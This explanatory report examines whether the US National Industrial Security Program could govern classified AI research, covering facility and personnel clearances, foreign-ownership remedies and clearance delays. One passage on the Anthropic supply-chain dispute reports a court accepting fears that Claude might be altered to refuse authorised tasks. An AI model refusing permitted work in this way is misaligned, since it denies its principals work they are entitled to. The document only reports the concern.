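# The National Industrial Security Program as a model for classified AI work

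## What is the National Industrial Security Program, and why is it proposed for AI work?

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) is the system through which the United States government shares classified information with private companies, universities and other outside bodies, and checks that they protect it. Its members range from one-person firms with a single contract to some of the largest companies in the country, and more of them work for the Defense Department than for any other agency. In 2026 several leading AI companies agreed to put their models on the military's classified networks. A broader idea is that the government could try to protect the research behind advanced AI by bringing the many groups that do it into the NISP.

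### Levels, need-to-know and the four approvals

Classified information is information that the government has formally marked because its disclosure could damage national security. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the online text of the regulation that governs the program, defines three levels by the harm that release could cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that harm.

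Only government officials with written authority can make the first decision to classify information. A contractor's staff carry existing markings over to the new documents they write, but a company cannot classify its own invention merely because it thinks the invention is dangerous.

Some classified material has restrictions beyond those of its classification level. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence material that reveals sources, methods or analysis. Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material used in them.

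A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but does not grant access by itself. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", which means that a holder of the information has decided the person requires it for a particular classified contract or program. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarine radios is not entitled to see satellite designs. This restriction fits poorly with how research laboratories work, because people there learn a good deal from other teams' results.

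For a company to "get cleared", as people loosely call it, the government may have to approve four things: the organisation, the person, the room and the computer.

A facility clearance is a decision that a company, university or other organisation is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. Despite the name, it applies to the organisation, not its building, and it gives no right to store classified material. Many cleared contractors store none because their employees work on it at a military base or on another contractor's premises. Their sites are called non-possessing facilities. An organisation cannot apply for a clearance on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, based on a real need for access.

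Each employee who will see classified material then needs a personnel clearance, which is a decision about that individual. An organisation that wants to keep classified material on its own premises also needs approved storage. Papers and disks can go in a government-approved safe. Items too large or awkward to lock away each night need a "closed area" that meets the regulation's standards, and SCI needs an accredited room called a SCIF. The government must also authorise any computer system that processes classified information. A company can hold a facility clearance and employ hundreds of cleared people without having an approved room or computer of its own.

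### One program in place of many

In April 1990, President George H. W. Bush told the National Security Council to look into a single industrial security program. At the time, a company that worked for several agencies had to follow each agency's rules for protecting the same level of information. An estimated 21 agencies set their own requirements, and even the type of safe required for a given item could vary from contract to contract. The background section of the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that introduced the current regulation, describes this as a burden on both companies and the government that also raised the price of what the government bought.

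Executive Order 12829, signed in January 1993, created the NISP to replace these separate programs. For years, a Defense Department manual, the NISPOM, set out contractors' detailed duties. The department then turned the manual into a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, known as the NISPOM rule. It took effect on 24 February 2021, and contractors had six months to comply with most of it. The aim is for contractors to protect classified information about as well as the government protects its own, "where practicable". The rule also added a requirement that cleared employees report certain foreign contacts and get approval before private trips abroad. This requirement matters more in AI than in a field with fewer international ties, such as shipbuilding.

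The program is only partly "single." The executive order did not change the existing legal powers of the nuclear, intelligence and homeland security authorities, and five agencies, called cognizant security agencies in the regulation, are now responsible for security under the program.

| Body | Part in the program |
|---|---|
| Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives | Oversees policy, reports to the president each year, chairs a committee of government and industry members |
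| Defense Department (cognizant security agency) | Acts as executive agent: issues and maintains the NISPOM rule and serves other agencies by agreement |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Clears and inspects contractors for the Defense Department and the agencies it serves; authorises their classified computers |
| Energy Department (cognizant security agency) | Clears and inspects its own contractors |
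| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (cognizant security agency) | Does the same for the companies under its authority |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (cognizant security agency) | Sets the rules for SCI and other intelligence sources and methods, and controls access to them |
| Department of Homeland Security (cognizant security agency) | Controls the sharing of classified information with operators of critical infrastructure; gets its other industrial security services from the Defense Department |

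Most contractors deal mainly with DCSA. The Defense Department formed it in 2019 by merging its own industrial security service, the government's main background-investigation bureau, and the office that decided on the department's personnel clearances. One agency therefore handles both the company and its staff.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the program's scale in *Industrial Security* (2026). DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, covering an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts. In fiscal year 2025, it had 479 people working on industrial security and spent $163 million on it, compared with well over $1 billion a year on vetting individuals.

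If each classified computer system serves a single site, at least 7,000 cleared facilities have no such system of their own. The typical member of the program therefore seems rather different from an AI laboratory, whose work happens almost entirely on computers.

### Where AI companies already meet the system

Until the deals of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI tool that the Pentagon allowed in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the government had never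 done to an American firm. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the clearest public account of how such an arrangement works. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and keeps control of the safety software that runs with them. It promised "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers" to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" (alignment researchers study how to make models behave as their makers intend). Some OpenAI employees therefore work, or soon will, under the rules described above, though the company did not say how many cleared people it has or at what level. An addition to the terms dated 2 March excludes the Defense Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless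 they sign a new agreement.

On 1 May the Pentagon brought more companies into its classified AI work. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (the Trump administration calls the Defense Department the War Department) lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these develop models, while others mainly supply chips or cloud computing. They are to provide their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are military security grades for cloud systems. Level 6 handles information up to Secret. Level 7 is a semi-official term (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the Pentagon did not define it in the announcement. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and that others were still settling the details.

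More than 600 Google employees signed a letter urging their chief executive to refuse classified work, the Washington Examiner reported. Google went ahead with the work under a contract that gives it no right to veto lawful government decisions about operations.

Removing Claude took longer than the Pentagon had planned. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He also told reporters that it had been a mistake to depend on one model, whoever made it (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the Pentagon confirmed to the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. Sources told the BBC that Claude had stayed in use until the start of that month, including for operations against Iran (summarized in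 吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

The courts have split over the supply chain risk label, which the government applied under two laws. In August a federal judge in California found one of the designations to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, but for now the Pentagon can keep the company out of its work. In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s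 Case Next?*, still expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed three earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

This dispute was about terms of use, and the government used supply-chain law, which is separate from the NISPOM rule. It still matters to the program because an AI company can do classified work for two years and then lose it for reasons that have little to do with how well it keeps secrets. The Pentagon's answer is to have several suppliers, which means more organisations and people to clear.

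### From using a model to doing research in secret

The 2026 agreements cover the use of finished models. A company trains a model in its ordinary offices, on its ordinary computers, with staff who mostly need no clearance. It then makes the model available on a network the government has approved for classified information. This information enters only then, through the questions cleared users ask and the documents they give the model. The security rules are meant to keep the government's information from leaking.

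These protections do much less for the AI model itself. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If the developer also keeps the weights on its commercial servers, a thief can steal them there without breaching the classified network. The training methods are similarly exposed, because the developer's own researchers know them and record them in code and notes.

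If AI research were classified, the methods, the experimental results and perhaps the weights would themselves be secret, and the rules would apply from the first experiment. A researcher would need a personnel clearance and a need-to-know before reading a colleague's results. The offices and the computers that train the models would also need approval.

The proposal examined here assumes a government-backed AI program that spreads its work over many companies, university teams and laboratories ("AI research groups"). The government would classify some or all of what these groups produce. The NISPOM rule requires an organisation to have a facility clearance before it gets access to classified information, so every group doing classified work would need one. The agency running the program could sponsor the main contractors for clearance, and they could in turn sponsor the groups they bring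 in.

The National Industrial Security Program already exists, so a new AI program could use it without waiting for Congress to create another system. Its definition of a contractor includes educational bodies, and its definition of a classified contract includes grants, so it covers university teams as well as companies. Members accept government inspection and can lose their clearance if inspectors find serious weaknesses. The program would also give AI laboratories, which have different ideas of good security, a common minimum standard.

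The program also deals with the kind of adversary that AI developers worry about. GAO noted that in 2023 DCSA identified thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to get classified information and technology from industry. That figure shows that the agency knows the threat, but also that membership in the program does not stop the attempts.

Five hundred new AI research groups would add about 4 percent to the facilities that DCSA already oversees, so their number alone would not overwhelm the system. Meeting each group's needs would be harder. Thousands of today's members need only cleared staff who work somewhere else, but a group that trains models in secret also needs approved rooms and computers, either its own or borrowed.

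## How does a company get a facility clearance, and what if it has foreign investors?

Five hundred AI research groups would add little to the NISP's total membership but would greatly increase the number of newcomers it handles each year. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide on a job board for cleared workers that draws on DCSA's budget papers and briefings, reports that DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025. Clearing 500 more organisations in a year would raise that number by about 44 percent. Each would need a sponsor and cleared officials, and many would have to explain their foreign investors.

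### Sponsorship

The process starts with a sponsor, either an agency or an already cleared contractor. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the part of the NISPOM rule on facility clearances, the sponsor can act as soon as the company needs classified access to meet a US or foreign government requirement, which may be while the company is bidding for a contract.

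The main evidence that a company needs a clearance is the DD 254, a form that sets out which parts of a contract are classified. An agency that has awarded a contract sends DCSA the DD 254 and the statement of work. Before an award, it sends details of the solicitation and its authorisation for bidders to see classified material. A cleared prime contractor can also request a clearance for a subcontractor. Jones notes that if the prime contractor chooses a firm without a clearance, it must ask the responsible agency to start the process.

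The prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will see anything classified. A university that won an AI contract and passed all the classified work to two companies would still need a facility clearance.

Companies cannot sponsor themselves because each new member is another organisation whose staff know secrets and which DCSA must inspect. The government gains nothing by admitting a company that merely wants the status. A company may not even use its facility clearance in advertising, though it can advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance.

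However, the rule puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A firm without a clearance can bid for a classified contract if preparing the bid requires no access to classified information, but it cannot start the classified work until it is cleared. An agency in a hurry therefore has a reason to pick a firm that is already cleared. The newcomer can instead look for subcontracts from a cleared prime contractor, though that contractor may also be its competitor.

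DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, set up a pilot called BRIDGES to help with this problem. Small firms that have not worked with the department propose ideas, and DARPA sponsors the firms it selects for facility clearances so that they can join classified research. Sponsorship starts the clearance process, but a firm still has to pass the checks on its managers and owners.

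Sponsors also make mistakes. Jones lists the five most common reasons for rejecting a sponsorship request, taken from a June 2022 DCSA briefing. Some requests showed no obvious need for classified access, or relied on a solicitation that did not require access before the award. Others lacked the agency's authorisation, came with an incorrect DD 254, or contradicted the form.

An AI laboratory therefore cannot join the NISP just because it fears that someone will steal its models. The office running a government AI program would first have to decide what was classified, and then describe each group's need for access on a DD 254. That is harder for exploratory research than for building a radio to a fixed design. If the office sponsored hundreds of groups before deciding which experiments were classified, DCSA would have good grounds to reject its sponsorship requests.

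### Ownership papers and key officials

Once DCSA accepts a sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email with two deadlines. The company must submit its corporate documents and forms by day 20, and its key officials' investigation requests and fingerprints by day 45, counting weekends and holidays. The company cannot file the investigation requests until DCSA has reviewed the first set of documents, so meeting the second deadline depends partly on DCSA.

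The documents must show who controls the company. They include its governance papers, a list of its key managers, a certificate of its foreign ties (form SF 328) and a chart tracing its ownership up to whoever controls the ultimate parent. The company must exist under US law, including state, territorial or recognised tribal law, and be located in the United States or its territories. It also needs a record of lawful business conduct and enough cleared employees to run a security program.

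Three officials must hold personnel clearances at the level of the facility clearance. eCFR's *Procedures*, another part of the NISPOM rule, requires all three to be US citizens except in exceptional circumstances:

- The senior management official is accountable for the management and operations of the facility, and cannot delegate that accountability to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer runs the security program.
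- The insider threat official runs the program for detecting employees who might misuse their access.

One person can hold more than one of these posts, which helps small firms.

The company must also list anyone who owns a majority of its shares or has the authority to influence its management or its classified work. Jones gives the example of a silent investor with a veto on the board. DCSA decides whether each person needs a clearance or whether the company can formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board adopts a resolution, in wording the rule prescribes, affirming that the person will have no classified access and does not hold a position from which they could harm the company's classified work.

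This model suits companies better than universities. ISOO's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026) records a discussion of the problem at the program's joint government and industry advisory committee. Jane Dinkel, an industry member, complained that DCSA puts universities through the same process as businesses, although universities are organised differently and have kinds of board members that companies do not. Jeffrey Spinnanger, representing the Defense Department, accepted the criticism. He said the NISPOM rule already allows some latitude over exclusions, but the department's own policies are ambiguous and inconsistent. His office was preparing guidance to give DCSA more flexibility. The guidance would matter a good deal to an AI program with many university teams, since a university may have dozens of trustees who will never see anything classified.

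If DCSA approves the company, the facility clearance lasts until DCSA ends or revokes it. DCSA can also grant an interim clearance, at its sole discretion, while the investigations continue. For a single, narrowly defined contract, a government agency can request a limited clearance, but it must explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk.

### Returned packages and waiting times

According to its December 2025 newsletter, cited by Jones, DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 clearance packages a year and returns 67 percent of them because something is missing or incomplete. The usual faults are in the ownership charts, the SF 328 answers and the lists of managers, which often contradict the company's governance documents. Some companies send a chart of their staff when DCSA wants a chart of their owners. At a 67 percent return rate, 500 AI research groups would have about 335 packages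 returned on their first attempt.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) reported that DCSA was rejecting more than 50 percent of sponsorship packages and 70 percent of packages for initial or upgraded clearances. The newer 67 percent figure does not show an improvement, because it combines package types that the earlier figures separated, and because DCSA distinguishes returned packages from rejected ones.

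DCSA responded in 2023 by allowing fewer chances to correct defective submissions. If a sponsor resubmits a request with the same defects, DCSA removes it from the queue. If a company resubmits its clearance package with the same defects, DCSA discontinues the package but leaves the sponsorship in place. DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023) also committed the agency to notifying the affected parties when it returned, rejected or discontinued a package.

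Better instructions might help first-time applicants more. DCSA is writing a new Facility Clearance Handbook to reduce rework and rejected sponsorships among new entrants, but it was still a draft in final internal coordination in March 2026, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Most of the common faults are clerical, so a government AI program could also prevent many of them by hiring a few people to check its groups' paperwork before submission.

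DCSA tells applicants that it cannot say how long a facility clearance will take because there are too many variables, and Jones found no official document that gives an average. The number of pending cases fell to 247 in fiscal year 2025, from earlier counts of 307 and 482, but these counts do not show how long any one company waited.

If a company's managers have no clearances, their personal investigations probably take up most of the time needed to get a facility clearance. ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, reported in September 2026 that Top Secret cases took 243 days on average. Secret cases took 59 days to investigate and another 117 to adjudicate.

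DCSA's targets for its own checks are much shorter. In a plan published in June, DCSA (2026) aims to complete 90 percent of facility clearance and FOCI vetting within 14 days of receiving a package, and the rest within 30 days. If a company needs a remedy for foreign ownership, DCSA aims to have it in place within 45 days on average. At current speeds, a full investigation of a manager who has never held a clearance cannot fit within 14 days, so a newcomer could still wait months after DCSA has finished checking the company itself.

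The plan also relies on a new computer system, NI2, which DCSA intends to have fully operational by the end of September 2027. But Jones reports that the part that handles facility clearances is not due until fiscal year 2028.

The government shutdown of autumn 2025 may have added to the delays, but accounts of its effect differ. Spinnanger told the March meeting that it had changed little besides the size of officials' paychecks, but this remark was about how hard officials worked, not how many companies DCSA cleared. An industry member at the same meeting was still waiting for news on a technical policy that officials had been working on before the shutdown.

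### When foreign investment becomes a problem

The Department of Defense's rule treats a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide its affairs in a way that could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. The power can be direct or indirect, and it can come from shares, a contract or a right to influence the choice of directors. The test also covers power that a foreign government has not yet used. eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a companion regulation, also defines the test in terms of foreign interests, which include foreign governments, foreign companies and any person who is not a US citizen or national.

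The rule sets no percentage at which FOCI begins. DCSA considers the size of the foreign stake and traces it through each layer of parent companies. It also looks at whether a foreign government owns any of it, whether the parties have a record of spying on US targets or breaking US law, and how sensitive the classified information would be. A 10 percent stake may cause little trouble if it belongs to a fund from a close ally with no say in management, but could cause a great deal if it belongs to a state-owned fund with a veto over major decisions.

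Companies disclose their foreign ties on form SF 328. It covers foreign shareholders, directors and managers who are not US citizens, foreign rights to appoint directors, and contracts, debts and income from abroad. The version used for years before 2025 required a company to report any foreign holding of 5 percent or more in a class of its shares. A "yes" answer does not disqualify the company, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) must then decide whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) and, if so, what remedy would be enough.

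An applicant under FOCI cannot receive classified information until it has a remedy that satisfies DCSA. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates a remedy in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is at risk. If the company refuses a remedy, DCSA will invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts.

DCSA issued a revised SF 328 in May 2025, and industry has found it hard to complete. The main complaint is about Question 11, which covers any contract, agreement or understanding with any foreign person or organisation. Dinkel said companies need months of internal coordination to answer such questions, and doubted that DCSA had much interest in an unclassified consulting agreement with somebody from Costa Rica. She asked DCSA to limit the question to what it needs for a FOCI decision.

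Question 11 could be absurdly broad for an AI developer. A company with a public chatbot may have millions of foreign users who have accepted its terms of service, and on a literal reading, each is a foreign person with whom the company has an agreement.

The deadline for updates adds to the burden, because a company has about 30 days to submit a new form when its answers change significantly. The rule is less specific, but Dinkel said 30 days had become the agreed period. She proposed that companies email their DCSA representative at once and take longer over the form. The deadline would burden AI companies that raise money every few months more than a shipyard whose owners rarely change.

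Relief may be slow. ISOO's *NISPPAC Committee Report* (2025) noted that DCSA was working on guidance and training for the form in May 2025. Industry was still asking for guidance ten months later. Spinnanger said his office had many of the same questions about the revisions. He also said officials saw a growing need to use the form's information in other government decisions. That gives them a reason to keep the form broad.

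A cleared contractor must also tell DCSA when it begins negotiating a merger with or sale to a foreign interest, and include a plan for dealing with the resulting FOCI. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, may review the same deal in parallel, with different deadlines. If DCSA and the parties cannot agree on a remedy, DCSA can recommend a full investigation by the committee.

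### What each remedy takes from the foreign owner

FOCI can also arise without foreign shareholders, such as when a company depends on a foreign lender or earns most of its money from one foreign customer. To reduce this influence, the company can repay or renegotiate the loan, find other customers, or separate the division that does classified work from the rest of the business.

For foreign shareholdings, DCSA has five main remedies. Which one it chooses depends largely on whether the investor has board rights or effective control.

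| Remedy | Investor's position | What the investor gives up | What the investor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director, and no other right to a board seat | Any access to classified information | Its shares and votes |
| Security control agreement | A right to board representation, but no effective control | Classified access, and a board without independent outsiders | Its place on the board |
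| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | Classified access and any majority on the board | A minority of seats and a direct voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | Its voting rights and day-to-day influence | Legal title, financial benefits and, if agreed, a veto over a few major decisions |
| Voting trust | Effective ownership or control | Its voting rights and legal title to the shares | Financial benefits and, if agreed, a veto over a few major decisions |

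A board resolution is mostly paperwork. The directors identify the foreign shareholder and its shares, and certify that the shareholder can be kept from accessing classified information. The company renews the certification every year.

Both kinds of security agreement change who sits on the company's board. Under a security control agreement, at least one director must be a cleared US citizen from outside the company. Under a special security agreement, these outside directors must outnumber the directors who represent the foreign owner, according to 2023 slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association. Outside directors must live in the United States and have no previous ties to the company or its foreign owner, so a start-up could not give the seat to an early adviser.

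A special security agreement also makes it harder for the company to see the most closely held information, including Top Secret information, SCI, nuclear weapons data and special access programs (projects with extra restrictions). The government must normally first make a "national interest determination" that access is consistent with US security. Another agency may have to agree too. For SCI, that agency is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

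Proxy agreements and voting trusts avoid that restriction by taking control away from the foreign owner. US citizens approved by the government vote the owner's shares and sit on the company's board, and they must be able to act independently. The agreement can still require the owner's consent for a few decisions, such as a merger, bankruptcy or the sale of most of the company's assets. Unlike a proxy agreement, a voting trust also transfers legal title in the company to the trustees, according to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

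A company can get Top Secret work more easily under a proxy agreement than under a special security agreement, but its controlling investor has to give up control instead of keeping some influence. If the government classified frontier AI research as Top Secret, foreign-controlled companies would have a strong reason to choose a proxy agreement, though their investors might prefer to sell.

All four formal agreements, from the security control agreement upward, require the board to have a permanent security committee. The facility security officer advises this committee, and its chair sends DCSA a compliance report every year. DCSA also meets with the committee at least once a year.

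The companies usually need extra plans. A technology control plan keeps employees and visitors who are not US citizens away from information they are not authorised to see, for example with separate work areas and badges. An electronic communications plan can separate the company's networks and email from the investor's. The company generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent. If the company and the investor exchange services, DCSA may require a plan for those dealings. DCSA treats the remedy as final only after it has approved the plans it requires.

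### Checks on unclassified contracts

Congress has extended checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to companies that handle no classified information. Section 847 of the defense authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 requires the Defense Department to examine the ownership of companies with contracts or subcontracts worth more than $5 million. Most purchases of commercial products and services are exempt.

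DCSA was still preparing for this work in 2026. GAO found that the agency had added 42 people to its industrial security headquarters in fiscal year 2025, partly because a statute required it to expand its vetting of companies. In March 2026, an industry member of the advisory committee listed the "847 process" among the NI2 functions still in development.

Under Section 847, AI research groups could face a FOCI check even if they keep their work unclassified. The commercial exemption would probably cover a subscription to an ordinary AI model, but probably not a $10 million contract to develop new training methods for the military.

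### What this means for AI companies

Foreign money is common in the AI industry. SoftBank, a Japanese company, held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. OpenAI nevertheless promised in 2026 to provide the Pentagon with engineers who hold security clearances, which suggests that a large foreign shareholder does not necessarily keep a company out of classified work.

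By itself, an 11 percent holding without board rights would point to a board resolution, the lightest remedy, while a right to a board seat would point to a security control agreement. State-owned funds may face closer scrutiny even with smaller stakes, because DCSA treats foreign government ownership as a separate factor.

An AI company's business dealings with its investors may be a bigger difficulty than the shares they hold. Some investors also buy the company's services or finance its data centers. Such an investor may own only a few percent of the company and still have considerable influence, because the company would struggle to replace the investor's money or computing power. DCSA would have to assess these contracts as well as the shareholding.

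A large company can try to limit the problem by putting its classified work in a separate US subsidiary. DCSA considers the parent and the subsidiary separately and decides whether the parent also needs a clearance. This arrangement suits a company that installs a finished model on a classified network. It is much less suitable when the research itself is secret, because the parent's researchers could be the people who invented the method, and they could not see the subsidiary's results without clearances.

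### A 30-person start-up

A hypothetical American AI start-up has 30 employees. Its founder and chief executive is a Canadian citizen who lives in California, and a foreign venture fund owns 15 percent of the shares. A cleared prime contractor wants to hire the start-up for research at the Secret level and agrees to sponsor it.

The founder, who is chief executive, is a bigger obstacle than the fund. The senior management official must be a cleared US citizen who is actually accountable for the facility, so she cannot hold that role. She also cannot give the title to a junior colleague and keep running the company herself. Formally excluding her would not work either while she remains chief executive, because the board would have to affirm that her position gave her no means of harming the company's classified work.

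The simplest solution is for a US citizen, perhaps a co-founder, to become chief executive while she becomes chief scientist for the unclassified research. DCSA would still look at her shares, and it considers all foreign interests together. If she owned 40 percent, she and the fund would hold 55 percent of the company between them. The company might then need a special security agreement, or a proxy agreement that gave her votes to approved US citizens. If she owned 5 percent and had no special rights, her stake would matter much less.

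In exceptional circumstances, a company under FOCI can get a limited clearance for a single contract without the usual remedies, though the start-up could not count on this. The agency behind the contract must confirm that access is essential, and the United States must normally have an industrial security agreement with the country concerned. Managers other than the facility security officer may then be citizens of that country, if its government provides security assurances about them. The limits on access apply to every employee, including the Americans. The foreign fund could complicate matters if it came from a different country.

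The fund's rights matter more than the size of its 15 percent stake. If the fund cannot appoint a director, a board resolution may be enough. But venture investors often want a board seat, which would probably require a security control agreement, with an outside director, a security committee and a technology control plan. That is a lot of administration for a company of 30 people. The fund might agree to give up its seat instead.

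The company then needs at least one employee to run security, who can also be the new chief executive. Suppose nobody has held a clearance before and the company takes the full 45 days to submit its investigation requests. If the officials' Secret clearances then take the average 176 days to investigate and adjudicate, the wait is about seven months from the welcome email. Returned paperwork or a dispute over FOCI would lengthen it. An interim clearance could shorten it, but DCSA's 2021 handbook ruled out interim clearances for companies whose foreign ownership had no remedy in place.

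During those months, the start-up could continue its unclassified research. Once the Secret work began, the founder could not see the classified results, even if the experiments used training methods she had invented.

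## Who can get a personnel clearance, and how long does it take?

Only US citizens can get an ordinary personnel clearance, so the Canadian founder in this example is ineligible, however long she has lived in California. A citizen can get one if an employer needs them for classified work and a background investigation leaves no serious doubts. Most applicants succeed, but according to figures DCSA presented in September 2026, contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one.

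### The citizenship rule and its exception

The NISPOM rule, published in the eCFR, requires applicants to prove their citizenship to their employer with an original or certified document, which can be a birth certificate or a naturalisation certificate. An AI researcher who moved from India and became a US citizen last year can apply, although investigators will ask about relatives and money abroad. Green card holders cannot apply because they are not citizens.

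A non-citizen can get access to classified information only through a Limited Access Authorization, which the rule reserves for "rare circumstances". The person qualifies only if they have unique or unusual skills urgently needed for a specific classified contract, and no American who is cleared or could be cleared is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must also approve the request.

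Even then, the authorisation does not cover Top Secret information, intelligence, nuclear weapons data or communications security material, such as the keys for military encryption. It also excludes anything that US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country. Non-citizens also cannot get temporary access while they wait for authorisation.

A government AI program might use these authorisations to give a few foreign specialists access to training methods classified as Secret, one contract at a time, but it could not use them for methods classified as Top Secret. Because much of the AI workforce is foreign, the citizenship rule would probably keep out more researchers than the background checks would.

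### From request to decision

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An employer must decide that access is essential to a classified contract, and it can request clearances only for its own employees and consultants. The rule requires contractors to keep these requests to a minimum and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". An AI research group therefore could not clear its whole staff in case a classified project came along.

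The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has drafted a policy on clearances for some overhead staff, whose pay does not come from a particular contract. The policy was close to being signed in March 2026, after industry members had waited more than three years for it, according to ISOO's minutes of that month's advisory committee meeting.

An employer can request a clearance before a new hire's first day if the candidate has accepted a written offer and the job will start within 45 days of the clearance being granted. This lets a researcher stay in their old job while waiting. A professor who advises a laboratory part-time can get a clearance as a consultant, but may see classified material only on the laboratory's premises or during authorised visits elsewhere.

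The applicant gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire, the SF 86, which covers past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, among other things. The facility security officer or another designated colleague checks that the answers are complete, and must not share them within the company or use them for any other purpose. In a 30-person start-up, the person checking the answers may also be the chief executive, which some applicants would find awkward.

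DCSA then investigates. One level of investigation covers Confidential and Secret clearances, and a deeper one covers Top Secret and SCI. Investigators use automated record checks wherever they can and hold interviews when the case requires them. They do not recheck facts that are unlikely to have changed, such as a degree. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

In the last stage, adjudication, officials weigh the findings against government-wide guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, money problems and criminal conduct. Access must be "clearly consistent" with national security interests, so any unresolved doubt counts against the applicant. If the decision is favourable, the employee signs the required nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness.

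DCSA can grant a temporary clearance at any level while the full investigation continues, as long as nothing adverse has turned up. The temporary clearance normally lasts no more than a year. It could save a new researcher months of waiting, but relying on it is risky for a project because DCSA can withdraw it and the employee cannot appeal.

Hiring someone who already has a clearance should be quicker still. Under the rule, the new agency accepts the existing decision without another investigation unless it learns of significant new adverse information. But transfers can run late, and GAO reported in 2024 that agencies did not keep contractors informed about delays. The intelligence agencies are planning a shared computer system to speed up transfers, but in March 2026 their representative could not say when it would be ready.

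### Separate approval for intelligence material

A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The authority responsible for the intelligence must also approve access, and the employee must receive a formal briefing, known as indoctrination, before starting SCI work.

This last step can leave cleared people idle. LaToya Coleman, an industry member of the advisory committee, complained in March 2026 that the military departments had made no progress for over a year on letting contractors give more of these briefings themselves. An Air Force pilot program had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work, according to ISOO's minutes. Jeffrey Spinnanger of the Defense Department promised to press for the same approach in the other services.

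DCSA's published clearance times stop at adjudication, so they leave out any later wait for an SCI briefing. An AI program that used intelligence material would have to add that wait to the 243-day average.

### What the published times measure

On average, a Top Secret clearance takes about 240 days from the employer's request and a Secret clearance about 195, according to figures ClearanceJobs reported from the advisory committee's September meeting. Clearances seem to have become slower during 2026, as DCSA had given totals of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025.

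But the two sets of figures measure different things. The earlier ones covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, as ClearanceJobs explained at the time. DCSA has since switched to an average of all cases to follow new government-wide standards for measuring performance.

| Clearance and measure | Days to start | Days to investigate | Days to adjudicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, fastest 90 percent, October to December 2025 | 19 | 140 | 68 | 227 |
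| Top Secret, all cases, reported September 2026 | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Secret, fastest 90 percent, October to December 2025 | 19 | 71 | 66 | 156 |
| Secret, all cases, reported September 2026 | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

The slowest tenth of cases can raise the average a lot. If the fastest nine-tenths of Secret cases took 156 days on average and the slowest tenth took 566, the average for all cases would be 197 days. The change in measurement could therefore account for the entire apparent increase.

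The figures suggest that investigations became faster. The average time for a Top Secret investigation fell from 140 days to 97, and for a Secret investigation from 71 to 59, even though adding the slowest cases should have raised both averages. Adjudication times rose steeply, but the published numbers do not show how much of that rise comes from the slow cases.

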